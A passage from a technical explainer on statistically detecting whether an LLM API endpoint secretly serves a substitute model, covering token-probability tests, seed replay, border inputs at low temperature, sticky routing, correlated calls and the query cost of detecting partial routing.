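Chernoff information can't exceed the smaller of the two KL divergences, so Zhang, Zhang and Qin describe the contribution of length as bounded. But that limit also rises with length. For the independent bits, it is 0.368 nats per bit, or 5.9 nats at 16 bits. The KL divergences can also keep growing after Chernoff information has stopped. For the models with a shared refusal, they reach 41 and 29 nats at 100 bits, while $C$ stays at 1.61.

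Their summary is therefore stronger than the proposition behind it. They write that evidence "accumulates across independent queries, not within one long response", but it does accumulate within the response in two of the four pairs above. The advantage of separate calls is that evidence grows linearly without any assumption about how the models generate text.

### Using the probability of each token

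Dependence between tokens is much easier to handle if the verifier can compute the claimed model's probability for every token. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) uses these probabilities to decide who wrote a text. The method is meant for users such as universities and companies that want to know whether a text came from a particular model, but the same calculation applies to a response from a suspect endpoint.

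The test works with surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of a token's probability given everything before it. Averaged over the text, this is the log-perplexity:

$$S_L = -\frac1L \sum_{t=1}^{L} \ln P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

If the claimed model generated the text, the expected surprisal at each position is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution there, which the verifier can also compute. The actual surprisal minus this entropy averages zero, whatever the earlier tokens were. The running sum of these differences is therefore a martingale, which means its expected next value always equals its current value, even though the tokens can depend on one another.

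Radvand and colleagues prove that the average difference concentrates around zero, and that the probability of a given deviation falls exponentially with the length of the text. Surprisal has no upper limit, because a token's probability can be arbitrarily small, so they first bound how often very large values occur. Their theorem covers sequences over a finite vocabulary, including text that one model generates and another scores. In that case, the log-perplexity concentrates around the average cross-entropy, which is the expected surprisal when the second model scores the first model's text.

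Average surprisal can distinguish the models that differ in repetition. Under the claimed model, a repeated bit has a surprisal of 0.105 nats and a changed bit has 2.303. The claimed model repeats 90% of the time, so its output averages 0.325 nats per bit, while the substitute repeats and changes equally often, so its output averages 1.204. After 100 bits, the average for the claimed model has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the two are easy to tell apart.

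Radvand and colleagues build two tests on this result. The first checks which of two known sets of models a text came from, such as those a company has approved and those it has banned. The second checks whether the text came from a known model or an unknown source, which may be another model or a person. For both tests, they prove that the rates of false alarms and misses fall exponentially with the length of the text. They also prove that for some pairs of models, no test can make errors fall faster than exponentially.

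These guarantees cover only alternatives that are distinguishable from the model, so they are consistent with the examples in which length adds nothing. The score works only if there is a gap between the surprisal of the model's own text and that of the alternative's text, and the gap persists as the text gets longer. With the copying models, every bit after the first has zero surprisal whichever model wrote it, so there is no lasting gap. With the shared refusal, the gap disappears whenever the response is the refusal.

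The gap can also be zero even when the models are easy to tell apart by other means. If the claimed model flips a fair coin, every string has a surprisal of 0.693 nats per flip. Text from the 0.9 coin gets the same score, even if 90% of it is heads. A verifier who knows the substitute's probabilities can avoid this problem by scoring the text under the substitute instead, which isn't possible when the source is unknown.

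If the verifier can only sample from the claimed model, it can estimate the probabilities by sampling the next token many times after each prefix. Radvand and colleagues found that with 1,000 samples, detection was nearly as good as with exact probabilities in most of their settings. A long text could require many calls, but they go to the trusted copy of the model, so the suspect endpoint receives only the original request.

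### Replaying the random draws

Even with exact probabilities, sampling noise remains. A model that gives a token a 30% chance will write it 30% of the time, so seeing it once proves little. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this noise by having the provider and verifier use the same random seed.

Many serving systems sample a token by adding random noise to the model's score for each token in its vocabulary and taking the largest total. If $\ell_i$ is the score of token $i$, $g_i$ is the noise and $T$ is the temperature, the system outputs the token with the largest $\ell_i + T g_i$. The noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, which makes each token win with exactly its intended probability. A verifier with the model's weights and the seed can repeat the draw:

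1. Feed the prompt and the provider's complete response into a trusted copy of the model, which returns the scores at every position in one pass.
2. Regenerate the noise from the shared seed and find the token $\hat t$ that should have won at each position.
3. Compare it with the token $t^*$ that the provider returned, using the margin

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

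4. Cap very large margins, average over many tokens, and flag the provider if the average is above a threshold set with outputs from honest machines.

The margin is zero when the tokens match, which happened for over 98% of tokens in honest runs. The rest differ because computers round numbers, so a sum can change slightly with the order of its additions. That order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first.

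Changing one token affects everything the model writes afterwards, so comparing complete responses would be a bad test. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen3-235B produced 80 different responses to the same input in 1,000 runs at temperature 0. Their own method avoids this problem by predicting each token from the provider's preceding tokens rather than the verifier's. One changed token then counts as one mismatch, and the comparison continues at the next position.

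With this method, 300 output tokens were enough to distinguish a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999. (AUC is the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen altered batch higher than an honest one.) Some other changes took more text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method reliably detected a wrong seed, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and a lower-precision memory cache within a few thousand tokens, even when honest providers used different types of GPU. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the temperature change was harder to detect because switching GPU types caused differences of a similar size.

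At temperature 0 there is no sampling noise to reproduce, so the verifier doesn't need a seed. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with an open model's weights can already check its providers by sending temperature-0 requests and replaying the answers. Longer responses help, though repeated requests don't, because each additional token is another place where a substitute's top choice could differ from the claimed model's.

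### What experiments say about length

A text-only verifier has none of these tools, so only experiments can show how much a longer response helps it. Zhang, Zhang and Qin asked three sizes of Qwen3 for random strings of different lengths and trained a classifier to identify the model from a single response. Guessing would be right a third of the time. With prompts in a chat format, the classifier's accuracy was 94% at 16 symbols, 100% at 32, 97% at 64, 83% at 128 and 89% at 256. With a more direct prompt, accuracy varied between 83% and 95% over lengths from 16 to 192, again with no steady trend. A straight line fitted to these results predicted the accuracy at a left-out length less well than the average did.

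This doesn't contradict the theorem that $C(L)$ never falls. A request for 32 symbols is a different prompt from a request for 16, and the model may start its answer differently. Zhang, Zhang and Qin make this point, and add that the theorem applies to the best possible test, whereas their classifier uses a fixed list of features. A direct test of the theorem would request 256 symbols every time and cut the responses at different points.

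Accuracy was also already 94% or 90% with the shortest strings, which left little room for improvement. By comparison, on a harder task with six Qwen3 models, accuracy rose from 62% with one call to 95% with 48. So the results show that asking for a longer string is an unreliable way to improve this classifier, but they don't show that the extra symbols contain no evidence.

In the same preprint, some of the prompts for sequences of bits or digits reached an AUC of at least 0.95 with a single response, but the prompt for one random bit never reached that level, even with 48 calls. If the bits of a sequence were just repetitions of the one-bit test, 48 separate bits should have beaten a 16-bit string. The prompts differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but the result fits models that differ mainly in how they continue a sequence.

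In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, to sample from 15 probability distributions, such as the uniform, the normal and a coin with a 70% chance of 1. For each distribution, they compared 1,000 draws produced in one response with 1,000 draws requested separately. They tested whether each set of draws matched the requested distribution, using a 1% significance level.

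Neither method worked well. In a single response, the median model passed for 7% of the distributions and the best model for 40%. With separate requests, 10 of the 11 models didn't pass for any of them.

For the 70% coin, the share of 1s in single responses was within 16 percentage points of the reference sample for every model. With separate requests, it was off by 27 points or more for eight of them. A model that always answers 1 would be off by about 30 points, so many of the models probably answered 1 almost every time. If both the claimed model and the substitute do this, the verifier learns very little from each call, which would explain why the one-bit prompt in IRIS did so poorly.

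Within one response, a model has its earlier draws in its context and can balance later ones against them. Zhao and colleagues attribute the better match to this self-correction, which means the draws are not independent. Their statistical tests assume independence, so passing one doesn't prove that the model samples well. For example, a response that repeats a block of seven 1s and three 0s would easily pass the test for a 70% coin.

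The balancing also has limits. When Zhao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 for 50 to 2,000 draws, the match in single responses got worse beyond 1,000 draws. A verifier therefore can't assume that evidence grows at the same rate throughout a very long response, the way evidence from a Markov chain would.

The study measures how far each model is from the requested distribution, but not how far the models are from each other. Poor randomness can help an auditor tell models apart if each model deviates from that distribution differently. Self-correction could make identification harder, because it moves the models' overall frequencies towards the same target, or easier, if the models correct themselves in different patterns. The pass rates don't show which effect is larger.

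### How to spend a fixed number of tokens

A verifier with a budget of $B$ output tokens can buy $m = B/L$ responses of length $L$. Zhang, Zhang and Qin give a rule for choosing $L$ when the verifier flags an endpoint as soon as one response looks sufficiently unlike the claimed model. Let $q(L)$ be the probability that a substitute's response of length $L$ triggers the flag. If the substitute answers every request, the probability of a miss is

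$$\big(1-q(L)\big)^{B/L} \le e^{-B\,q(L)/L}$$

so they choose the length that maximises $q(L)/L$, the detection probability per token.

The best response length depends on what triggers the flag. If any single position can trigger it, each added token usually helps less than the one before, and the rule favours the shortest responses. If the verifier needs a statistic of the whole string, such as how well it compresses, very short responses are useless and the best length is intermediate.

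The rule maximises a bound, though, and it can choose the wrong length when $q(L)$ is large. Here is an invented example with a budget of 192 tokens:

| Length | Responses | $q(L)$ | $q(L)/L$ | Bound on miss | Exact miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 1% | 0.0025 | 62% | 62% |
| 16 | 12 | 30% | 0.0188 | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 3 | 80% | 0.0125 | 9.1% | 0.8% |

The rule picks responses of 16 tokens, but testing with 64-token responses misses fewer substitutes. The exact quantity to maximise is $-\ln(1-q(L))/L$, where $q(L)$ is the chance that a response of $L$ tokens is flagged. The rule agrees with this when $q(L)$ is small, which Zhang, Zhang and Qin state as a condition. The condition is more likely to hold when the substitute answers only a small share of requests.

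The number of responses also affects false alarms. To keep the total false-alarm probability below 5%, a verifier can allow about 0.1% per response with 48 responses, or 1.7% with three. Splitting the budget into many short responses therefore requires a stricter threshold, which lowers $q(L)$. The formula omits this effect if $q(L)$ is measured at a fixed threshold.

When both distributions are known, the verifier can instead choose the response length $L$ that maximises the Chernoff information per token, $C(L)/L$. If the bits are independent, this value is the same for every length. One-bit responses are best for the copying models, but they cannot distinguish models that differ only in repetition.

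Longer responses become better value when prompts also cost money. For the models with a shared refusal, suppose a refusal costs as much as a normal answer. If only output tokens cost money, one-bit responses give the most evidence for the price. If each prompt also costs as much as 30 output tokens, the best length is about 24 bits.

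## When separate calls are not independent

Evidence grows in proportion to the number of calls only if each call is an independent sample. Under greedy decoding, the outputs may not be random at all. In other cases, a series of calls shares something the verifier can't see, such as a stored answer or an assigned server. Later calls then partly repeat the evidence from earlier ones, so the error falls more slowly than the exponential law predicts, or stops falling.

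### Repeating a prompt at temperature 0

On a fully deterministic endpoint, repeating a prompt under greedy decoding gives no new information after the first call. Suppose the expected model and a substitute give different top answers on 30% of a large set of prompts, and the verifier doesn't know which ones. If the verifier picks one prompt at random, it has a 70% chance of missing the substitute, whether it sends the prompt once or ten times. If it picks ten different prompts at random, that chance falls to 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%.

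Zhang, Zhang and Qin found that repetition helps most near temperature 1. For each prompt, they fitted an exponential curve to the fall in ranking error (1 minus the AUC) over the first few calls. The fitted rate was close to zero at temperature 0 and fell again above the peak. Prompts with less varied answers needed a higher temperature before repetition helped at all, and the prompt for a single coin flip needed a temperature of 2. For strings of 16 random bits, they couldn't fit a rate at temperatures of 0.5 or below, because one response already separated the models.

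A temperature of 1 doesn't guarantee varied responses. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin asked a local copy of Qwen3-8B for a random digit at that setting, it gave the same response all 120 times. Repeating the query would still help detect a substitute model that varies its answer.

The outputs of real systems vary slightly even at temperature 0, mainly because rounding differs with the hardware and the number of requests in a batch. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a more serious case. Anthropic's models compute token probabilities in 16-bit arithmetic, but a compiler ran some of the operations in 32-bit. The two sets of operations could produce different most probable tokens, and sometimes the most probable token dropped out altogether. This kind of variation depends on the state of the server, which may be the same for calls sent in quick succession, so it is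 not drawn afresh on each call.

### Border inputs

Repeating a prompt at low temperature becomes informative when two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely next token. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call such prompts border inputs and use them to detect when the model behind an endpoint changes.

Suppose only two tokens matter, and the model's score for the first is higher by $\Delta$. At temperature $T$ it writes the first token with probability

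$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

Suppose a small change to the model raises the gap by 0.01. The table shows how many independent calls guarantee an average error of at most 1%, for a prompt where the scores were tied before the change and for one where the gap was 1.

| Temperature | Calls if tied | Calls if the gap was 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 million | 1.6 million |
| 0.1 | 12,500 | 70 million |
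| 0.01 | 135 | about $10^{45}$ |
| 0.001 | 9 | about $10^{435}$ |

For a small change $g$ in the gap, the Chernoff information is approximately

$$C \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{8}\left(\frac{g}{T}\right)^2$$

Lowering the temperature increases $g/T$. On a tied prompt, $p(1-p)$ stays at ¼, so $C$ grows until the approximation breaks down. With any fixed nonzero gap, $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially as the second token becomes too rare for the verifier to see, and this soon outweighs the increase in $g/T$. For a gap of 1, the formula peaks at a temperature of about 0.42, and its rise and fall resembles the curve that Zhang, Zhang and Qin measured.

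Chauvin and colleagues prove a similar result for a full vocabulary. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a small change goes to zero if a single token is the most likely. If two or more tokens are tied for most likely, the ratio goes to infinity for almost every direction in which the weights could change.

Exact ties between real numbers should almost never happen, but Chauvin and colleagues find many in practice and attribute them to rounding and to variation between runs. Their method needs only the first token of each response:

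1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0, and keep those that produce more than one first token.
2. Send up to five of the selected prompts 50 times each, and record how often each token appears.
3. Later, send each prompt three more times and compare the frequencies. If the model has changed, the tie has usually broken and one token appears every time.

If two tokens are still equally likely, three calls on a single prompt all return the same token with probability 25%, and the chance that this happens on all five prompts is about 0.1%. The errors fall exponentially with more calls. The Chernoff information between a model that picks two tokens with equal probability and one that always picks the same token is ln 2, so each extra call halves the bound on the error. Chauvin and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for this case.

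The tests used nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, which were altered by fine-tuning, pruning or adding noise. The new method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The Hamming test of Gao and colleagues, run at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. The new method still had an AUC of 0.87 when the only change was one step of fine-tuning.

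Border inputs were common on commercial endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one on 73% of 131 endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each, and on 78% after trying more prompts and allowing some models to reason first. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, a redirect from Mistral-7B to the newer Ministral-3-14B.

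The method compares an endpoint with its own past behavior, so it can't detect a substitute model that was there from the start. A verifier also has to search for border inputs separately for each model, since an input that works for one works for another hardly more often than chance.

Chauvin and colleagues assume in their theory that repeated calls are independent. If the server's load determines which tied token comes out, calls made in quick succession could all return the same token. In their experiments, five prompts with ten calls each worked better than one prompt with 50 calls. A simpler explanation for this is that a given change to a model breaks some ties more clearly than others, but dependence between calls could also be a cause.

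### A condition shared by a whole session

Caching is the clearest example of a shared condition. If the endpoint stores its first answer and returns it to every later call, the later calls add no information. With the 0.5 and 0.9 coins and the test that flags an endpoint when at least 26 of 35 calls return "heads", caching raises the false-alarm probability from 0.30% to 50% and the miss probability from 0.17% to 10%, so the average error is the same as after one call.

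Most shared conditions are less extreme and make detection more likely in some sessions than in others. Let a session be a series of calls that share the same hidden condition, and suppose a substitute is behind the endpoint. Within one session, each call exposes the substitute with probability $p$, independently of the other calls. To keep things simple, suppose also that one exposing response is enough and that an honest endpoint never produces one. The verifier misses the substitute with probability $(1-p)^m$ if it knows the session's $p$. Since it doesn't know it, the miss probability is an average over sessions:

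$$\delta_m = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^m\big]$$

If $p$ is always 0.5, this is $0.5^m$, and seven calls bring it below 1%. If $p$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, then

$$\delta_m = \int_0^1 (1-p)^m\,dp = \frac{1}{m+1}$$

and getting to 1% takes 99 calls. The average value of $p$ is 0.5 in both cases, so the first call is equally useful in both.

| Calls | $p$ always 0.5 | $p$ uniform from 0 to 1 | $p$ = 0 in 5% of sessions, otherwise 0.5 |
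|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 52.5% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 12.5% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 99 | almost 0 | 1.0% | 5.0% |

In the last column, 5% of sessions reveal nothing, for example because every call in them reaches the claimed model. The miss probability therefore cannot fall below 5%, however many calls the verifier sends in the session.

The error falls slowly because early calls usually expose the substitute in sessions with a large $p$, leaving mostly sessions with a small $p$. When $p$ is uniform, the first call has a 50% chance of exposing the substitute. After ten calls without a detection, the next call has only a 1 in 12 chance. A verifier who estimates $p$ from first calls alone will therefore be too optimistic about later ones.

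Variation in $p$ does little harm if $p$ stays well above zero. If $p$ is uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.8, the average is still 0.5, and 11 calls are enough for a 1% miss probability. The miss probability still falls exponentially with the number of calls, at a rate set by the sessions with the lowest $p$.

### The same mathematics in answer checking

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, derives these results for systems that return a model's answer only if several calls to a checking model all accept it. If each check accepts a wrong answer with probability $\alpha$, the answer passes $k$ independent checks with probability $\alpha^k$. But some wrong answers are harder to spot than others, so Han lets $\alpha$ vary across answers. The probability of passing all $k$ checks is then the average of $\alpha^k$, and replacing $\alpha$ with $1-p$ gives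 the formula for a missed substitute.

Over many calls, the miss probability depends on how common the nearly undetectable cases are. If the density of $p$ near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, the miss probability falls like $m^{-b}$, where $m$ is the number of calls. The uniform distribution has $b = 1$.

Han also calculates how misleading the independence assumption can be. In the example, half of all answers are wrong before checking, and a check accepts a wrong answer 30% of the time on average. The correlation between two checks of the same wrong answer is 0.3, slightly below the 1/3 for a uniform $p$. Among answers that pass five checks, 4.7% are wrong, about 20 times the 0.24% expected under independence. Among those that pass ten, 1.8% are wrong, about 3,000 times the share expected under independence. Han has tested the model only on simulated data, so the size of these errors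 in real systems is unknown.

A floor on the miss probability also limits what a clean audit can show. If 5% of a dishonest provider's sessions contain no evidence of substitution, a session without a detection is at most 20 times as likely to come from an honest provider as from a dishonest one. After one session, however long, a verifier who started at even odds can be at most about 95% confident that the provider is honest.

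The false alarm rate can also vary between sessions, for example if an honest provider runs several kinds of hardware. Han describes a similar case, in which a checker sometimes rejects correct answers. In one example, checks accept correct answers 67% of the time on average and wrong ones 30%. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises to 78.7% after five checks, then drops to 62.3% after 20. Correct answers that pass nearly every check are rarer than wrong ones that do, so extra checks eventually remove correct answers faster. An audit that fails an endpoint on any one unusual response could behave the same way, in which case passing 20 calls would be weaker evidence of honesty than passing five.

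### Sticky routing

Providers run a model on many servers and choose one for each request. Routing is sticky if later requests from the same user tend to go to the same server. Anthropic has documented a case in which sticky routing made a fault harder to see. From 5 August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a longer context window and got worse responses. The bug affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

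About 30% of the Claude Code users who sent requests in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their follow-up requests were then likely to go to the same server, so some users had many bad responses while others saw nothing unusual. Anthropic says the reports looked contradictory and that its own evaluations didn't capture the problem. It attributes the degradation to bugs alone and says it never lowers quality because of demand.

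Suppose a verifier had tested the endpoint during the worst hour and, as an extreme case, each session stayed on one server. A single session would have had an 84% chance of reaching a correct server, whether it contained one call or a thousand. Twenty-seven calls from separate sessions would have had a 99% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. The real case was probably in between, because Anthropic describes stickiness in follow-up requests, and fresh calls from one account may have been spread more evenly.

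Zhang, Zhang and Qin simulated a milder form of stickiness. The claimed model was GPT-4o-mini, but they sent 30% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B and changed the routing only occasionally. Each audit used 80 calls.

| Average run of calls to one model | Audits that detected the substitute | Nominal 95% intervals containing the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 92% |
| 4 | 97% | 64% |
| 16 | 77% | 35% |

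With runs of 16, the audit contains only about five separate routing decisions. The substitute never answers in roughly one audit in six, which would account for most of the misses. The estimated share was still right on average, but the usual interval was much too narrow because it was calculated as if the 80 related calls were independent. Resampling whole blocks of neighbouring responses, instead of single responses, raised the coverage from 35% to 57%, but it couldn't do much better with so few blocks. Stickiness didn't add false alarms in this simulation, because an honest endpoint had only one model to route to.

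All of a verifier's calls can also share the same hidden condition. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a later incident in which three changes to Claude Code between March and April 2026 each affected a different part of the traffic. The changes did not affect the API or the model's weights, so testing the API would not have revealed the problems.

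As Cai and colleagues point out, a provider who recognises a test can answer it honestly, and the exponential law then describes only the test traffic.

### Spreading the calls

The simplest remedy is to use more sessions and fewer calls in each. If the hidden conditions of $s$ sessions are independent and each session has $r$ calls, the miss probability is

$$\delta = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^r\big]\Big)^s$$

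It falls exponentially again, this time in the number of sessions. With $p$ uniform from 0 to 1 and a 1% target, the verifier could choose any of these plans:

| Calls per session | Sessions | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |

Even a second session helps a lot. If 5% of sessions reveal nothing, two independent sessions will both reveal nothing only 0.25% of the time. If $p$ is 0.5 in the other sessions, two sessions of five calls each reduce the miss probability to 0.6%.

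The verifier has to vary whatever the hidden condition depends on. Using several accounts helps if the provider assigns servers by account, and spreading calls over the day helps if routing depends on load. Using new prompts helps if the provider returns stored answers or if the two models happen to agree on the earlier prompts. None of this lowers the floor if the condition holds across all accounts, times and prompts.

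Spreading queries across prompts and time also has drawbacks. The verifier needs a separate reference distribution for each new prompt, unless it uses a test like the rank-based one, which scores responses with a local copy of the model. An audit that lasts for weeks may also cover several different states of the endpoint. During Anthropic's incident, the share of misrouted requests rose from 0.8% at the start to 16% in the worst hour, less than four weeks later, so an average over the whole period would not have accurately described either point.

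### Measuring the correlation

A verifier can also measure how strongly calls within a session are related. Han shows that two calls per session are enough to estimate the correlation. Let $u_1$ be the share of calls that fail to expose the substitute, and $u_2$ the share of sessions in which both calls fail. Then

$$\rho = \frac{u_2 - u_1^2}{u_1(1-u_1)}$$

If half of all calls fail and the calls are independent, both calls in a session will fail a quarter of the time. If both fail a third of the time, the correlation $\rho$ is 1/3. In Han's simulation with 4,000 cases and a true correlation of 0.30, two calls per case gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave almost exact estimates.

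This calculation requires sessions in which the verifier knows a substitute was present, and the verifier doesn't know that for a suspect endpoint. The verifier can still check whether responses from the same session are more alike than responses from different sessions, which they shouldn't be on an honest endpoint with independent calls. If 30% of sessions go entirely to the 0.9 coin and the rest to the fair coin, two flips match 59.6% of the time when they come from the same session and 52.9% when they come from different sessions. Finding a difference of that size takes several hundred sessions. Caching or mixed hardware could also cause it, so the difference shows only that something behind the endpoint varies.

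The floor is much harder to measure than the correlation. Han compared two simulated cases in which 10% of wrong answers were very hard to catch. The checker always accepted those answers in the first case and accepted them 97% of the time in the second. Only the first case has a floor, but the results looked nearly the same with five checks per answer and differed clearly only with 50. Similarly, if each call in a session has a 3% chance of exposing the substitute, five calls will miss it 86% of the time. The verifier therefore needs long sessions to find out whether some sessions never expose the substitute, and a spread-out audit avoids long sessions.

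## When only a fraction of requests go to another model

A provider can save money without replacing the model on every request. Suppose it sends each request to a substitute with probability $\varepsilon$, the routing fraction, and answers the rest with the claimed model. If it decides independently each time, which sticky routing would violate, the verifier's responses are independent draws from a mixture:

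$$Q_\varepsilon(y) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(y) + \varepsilon\,R(y)$$

The verifier now has to distinguish $P$ from $Q_\varepsilon$ instead of from $R$. The error still falls exponentially with the number of queries, at rate $C(P,Q_\varepsilon)$, but this rate gets smaller as $\varepsilon$ does. If the claimed model is the fair coin and 10% of requests go to the 0.9 coin, the endpoint returns "heads" 54% of the time. Guaranteeing an average error of at most 1% then takes about 4,900 queries, compared with 35 when every request goes to the substitute. If only 1% of requests go to the substitute, it takes about 490,000.

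Coins are a hard case to detect because both models give the same two answers. Detection takes far fewer queries if the substitute often gives responses that the claimed model almost never gives.

### Responses the claimed model almost never gives

Zhang, Zhang and Qin call a response a tell if its score is above a threshold that few of the claimed model's responses reach. Let $q$ be the probability that a response from the substitute is a tell. In the simplest test, the verifier flags the endpoint as soon as it sees a tell.

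A query reaches the substitute and brings back a tell with probability $\varepsilon q$. The probability that this never happens in $m$ independent queries is

$$(1-\varepsilon q)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon q m}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to the target miss probability $\delta$ gives

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

For $q = 0.9$ and a 5% miss probability, the verifier needs 34 queries at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 333 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. (Without the exponential approximation, the numbers are 32 and 332.) If the routing fraction is ten times smaller, the verifier needs about ten times as many queries.

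The Chernoff information scales the same way. If the claimed model never produces a tell, and the substitute's other responses have the same distribution as the claimed model's, then $C(P,Q_\varepsilon) = -\ln(1-\varepsilon q)$, which is close to $\varepsilon q$ when $\varepsilon$ is small.

A provider can't avoid this test by dividing the diverted requests among several substitutes. If each produces tells with probability at least $q$, the formula holds with $\varepsilon$ as their combined share of the traffic.

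### What it costs to rule out false alarms

A verifier who flags the endpoint at the first tell needs tells to be very rare on an honest endpoint. If each honest response is a tell with probability $a$, the probability of at least one in $m$ queries is at most $ma$. Keeping false alarms below $\alpha$ therefore requires

$$a \le \frac{\alpha}{m}$$

A 5% limit allows a rate of 0.15% per response for the 34-query audit and 0.015% for the 333-query audit. A higher threshold makes honest tells rarer but lowers $q$, which increases the number of queries needed. Some pairs of models have no threshold that satisfies both requirements.

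The verifier also has to show that honest tells are this rare, which it can only do by sampling the claimed model. If $N$ samples contain no tells, the true probability of a tell could still be about $3/N$, since a model with that rate would produce none in $N$ samples 5% of the time. Combined with the condition above, this limits a 5% audit to about $N/60$ queries. Zhang, Zhang and Qin calculate that 1,000 reference samples certify at most 16 queries, 3,000 certify 50, and 10,000 certify 166. The 34-query audit therefore needs about 2,000 reference samples, and the 333-query audit about 20,000. These samples come from a trusted endpoint, so the verifier can collect them before the audit and reuse them.

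Those limits assume that no tell appears in the reference samples. One tell among 1,000 samples lowers the limit from 16 queries to 10. In an experiment with strings of 16 random bits, thresholds set from 1,000 samples gave total false-alarm rates of 9 to 14%, although the target was 5% or lower. With strings of eight digits, the rate was at most 4%.

If too many honest responses are tells for this test to work, the verifier can count tells and flag the endpoint when the count passes a threshold, but this takes more queries. Suppose 5% of honest responses are tells and $q$ is still 0.9. Keeping both error rates at 5% then takes about 120 queries at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 7,700 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, by a normal approximation.

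A query budget can be much too small if it ignores tells from honest endpoints. Zhang, Zhang and Qin estimate that if a 4-bit copy answers 10% of requests, detecting it takes about 86 queries for Qwen3-0.6B and 30 for Qwen3-4B, where every response from the copy was a tell. Their formula, $\ln(1/\delta)/(\varepsilon q)$, doesn't account for the roughly 5% of honest responses that also cross their threshold. A verifier who flagged an endpoint at the first tell would wrongly accuse 79% of honest endpoints within 30 queries. Counting tells instead, with both error rates at 5%, would take roughly 720 queries for Qwen3-0.6B and 100 for Qwen3-4B, so the larger model's copy is still easier to detect.

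### When both models give the same responses

Without a rare tell, the verifier has to detect small changes in how often ordinary responses appear. The chi-squared divergence measures how much evidence those changes provide:

$$\chi^2(R\|P) = \sum_y \frac{\big(R(y)-P(y)\big)^2}{P(y)}$$

The chi-squared divergence is zero if the models have the same distribution and infinite if the substitute can give a response that the claimed model can't. For the 0.5 and 0.9 coins, it is 0.64.

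To see how it determines the cost, give each response the value

$$T(y) = \frac{R(y)}{P(y)} - 1$$

which is positive if the substitute is more likely to give that response. On an honest endpoint, $T$ has mean 0 and variance $\chi^2$. On the mixture, its mean rises to $\varepsilon\chi^2$, while its variance hardly changes if $\varepsilon$ is small. The average of $T$ over $m$ responses has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\chi^2/m}$ in both cases.

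Let $z_{1-\alpha}$ be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$, which is 1.645 for 5%. The verifier flags the endpoint if the average is more than $z_{1-\alpha}$ standard deviations above zero. To keep misses below $\delta$, the mixture's mean must be another $z_{1-\delta}$ standard deviations above that threshold:

$$\varepsilon\chi^2 \ge (z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\delta})\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{m}}$$

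Solving for $m$ gives

$$m \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\delta})^2}{\varepsilon^2\,\chi^2(R\|P)}$$

With $\chi^2 = 1$ and a 5% rate for each type of error, this is about 1,080 queries at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 108,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Cutting the routing fraction tenfold now multiplies the number of queries by a hundred. A test that averages some other score also needs a number of queries proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, but usually with a larger constant.

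### Why a better test can't escape the square

Zhang, Zhang and Qin prove that the $1/\varepsilon^2$ scaling applies to every test if $\chi^2(R\|P)$ is finite. Their argument uses the sum $Z(\tfrac12)$ from the definition of Chernoff information, this time between $P$ and $Q_\varepsilon$. It has four steps:

1. The mixture differs from $P$ by $\varepsilon(R-P)$, so its chi-squared divergence from $P$ is exactly $\varepsilon^2\chi^2(R\|P)$.
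2. For any two distributions, $Z(\tfrac12)$ is at least 1 minus half the chi-squared divergence. Here that gives $Z(\tfrac12) \ge 1-\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\chi^2$.
3. Over $m$ independent queries, $Z(\tfrac12)$ becomes $Z(\tfrac12)^m$, which is at least $1-\tfrac12 m\varepsilon^2\chi^2$. The total variation distance between the two possible sets of responses is therefore at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{m\chi^2}$.
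4. No test can flag a dishonest endpoint more often than an honest one by more than this distance. Meeting both error targets requires a difference of at least $1-\alpha-\delta$.

Together, these steps give

$$m \ge \frac{(1-\alpha-\delta)^2}{\varepsilon^2\,\chi^2(R\|P)}$$

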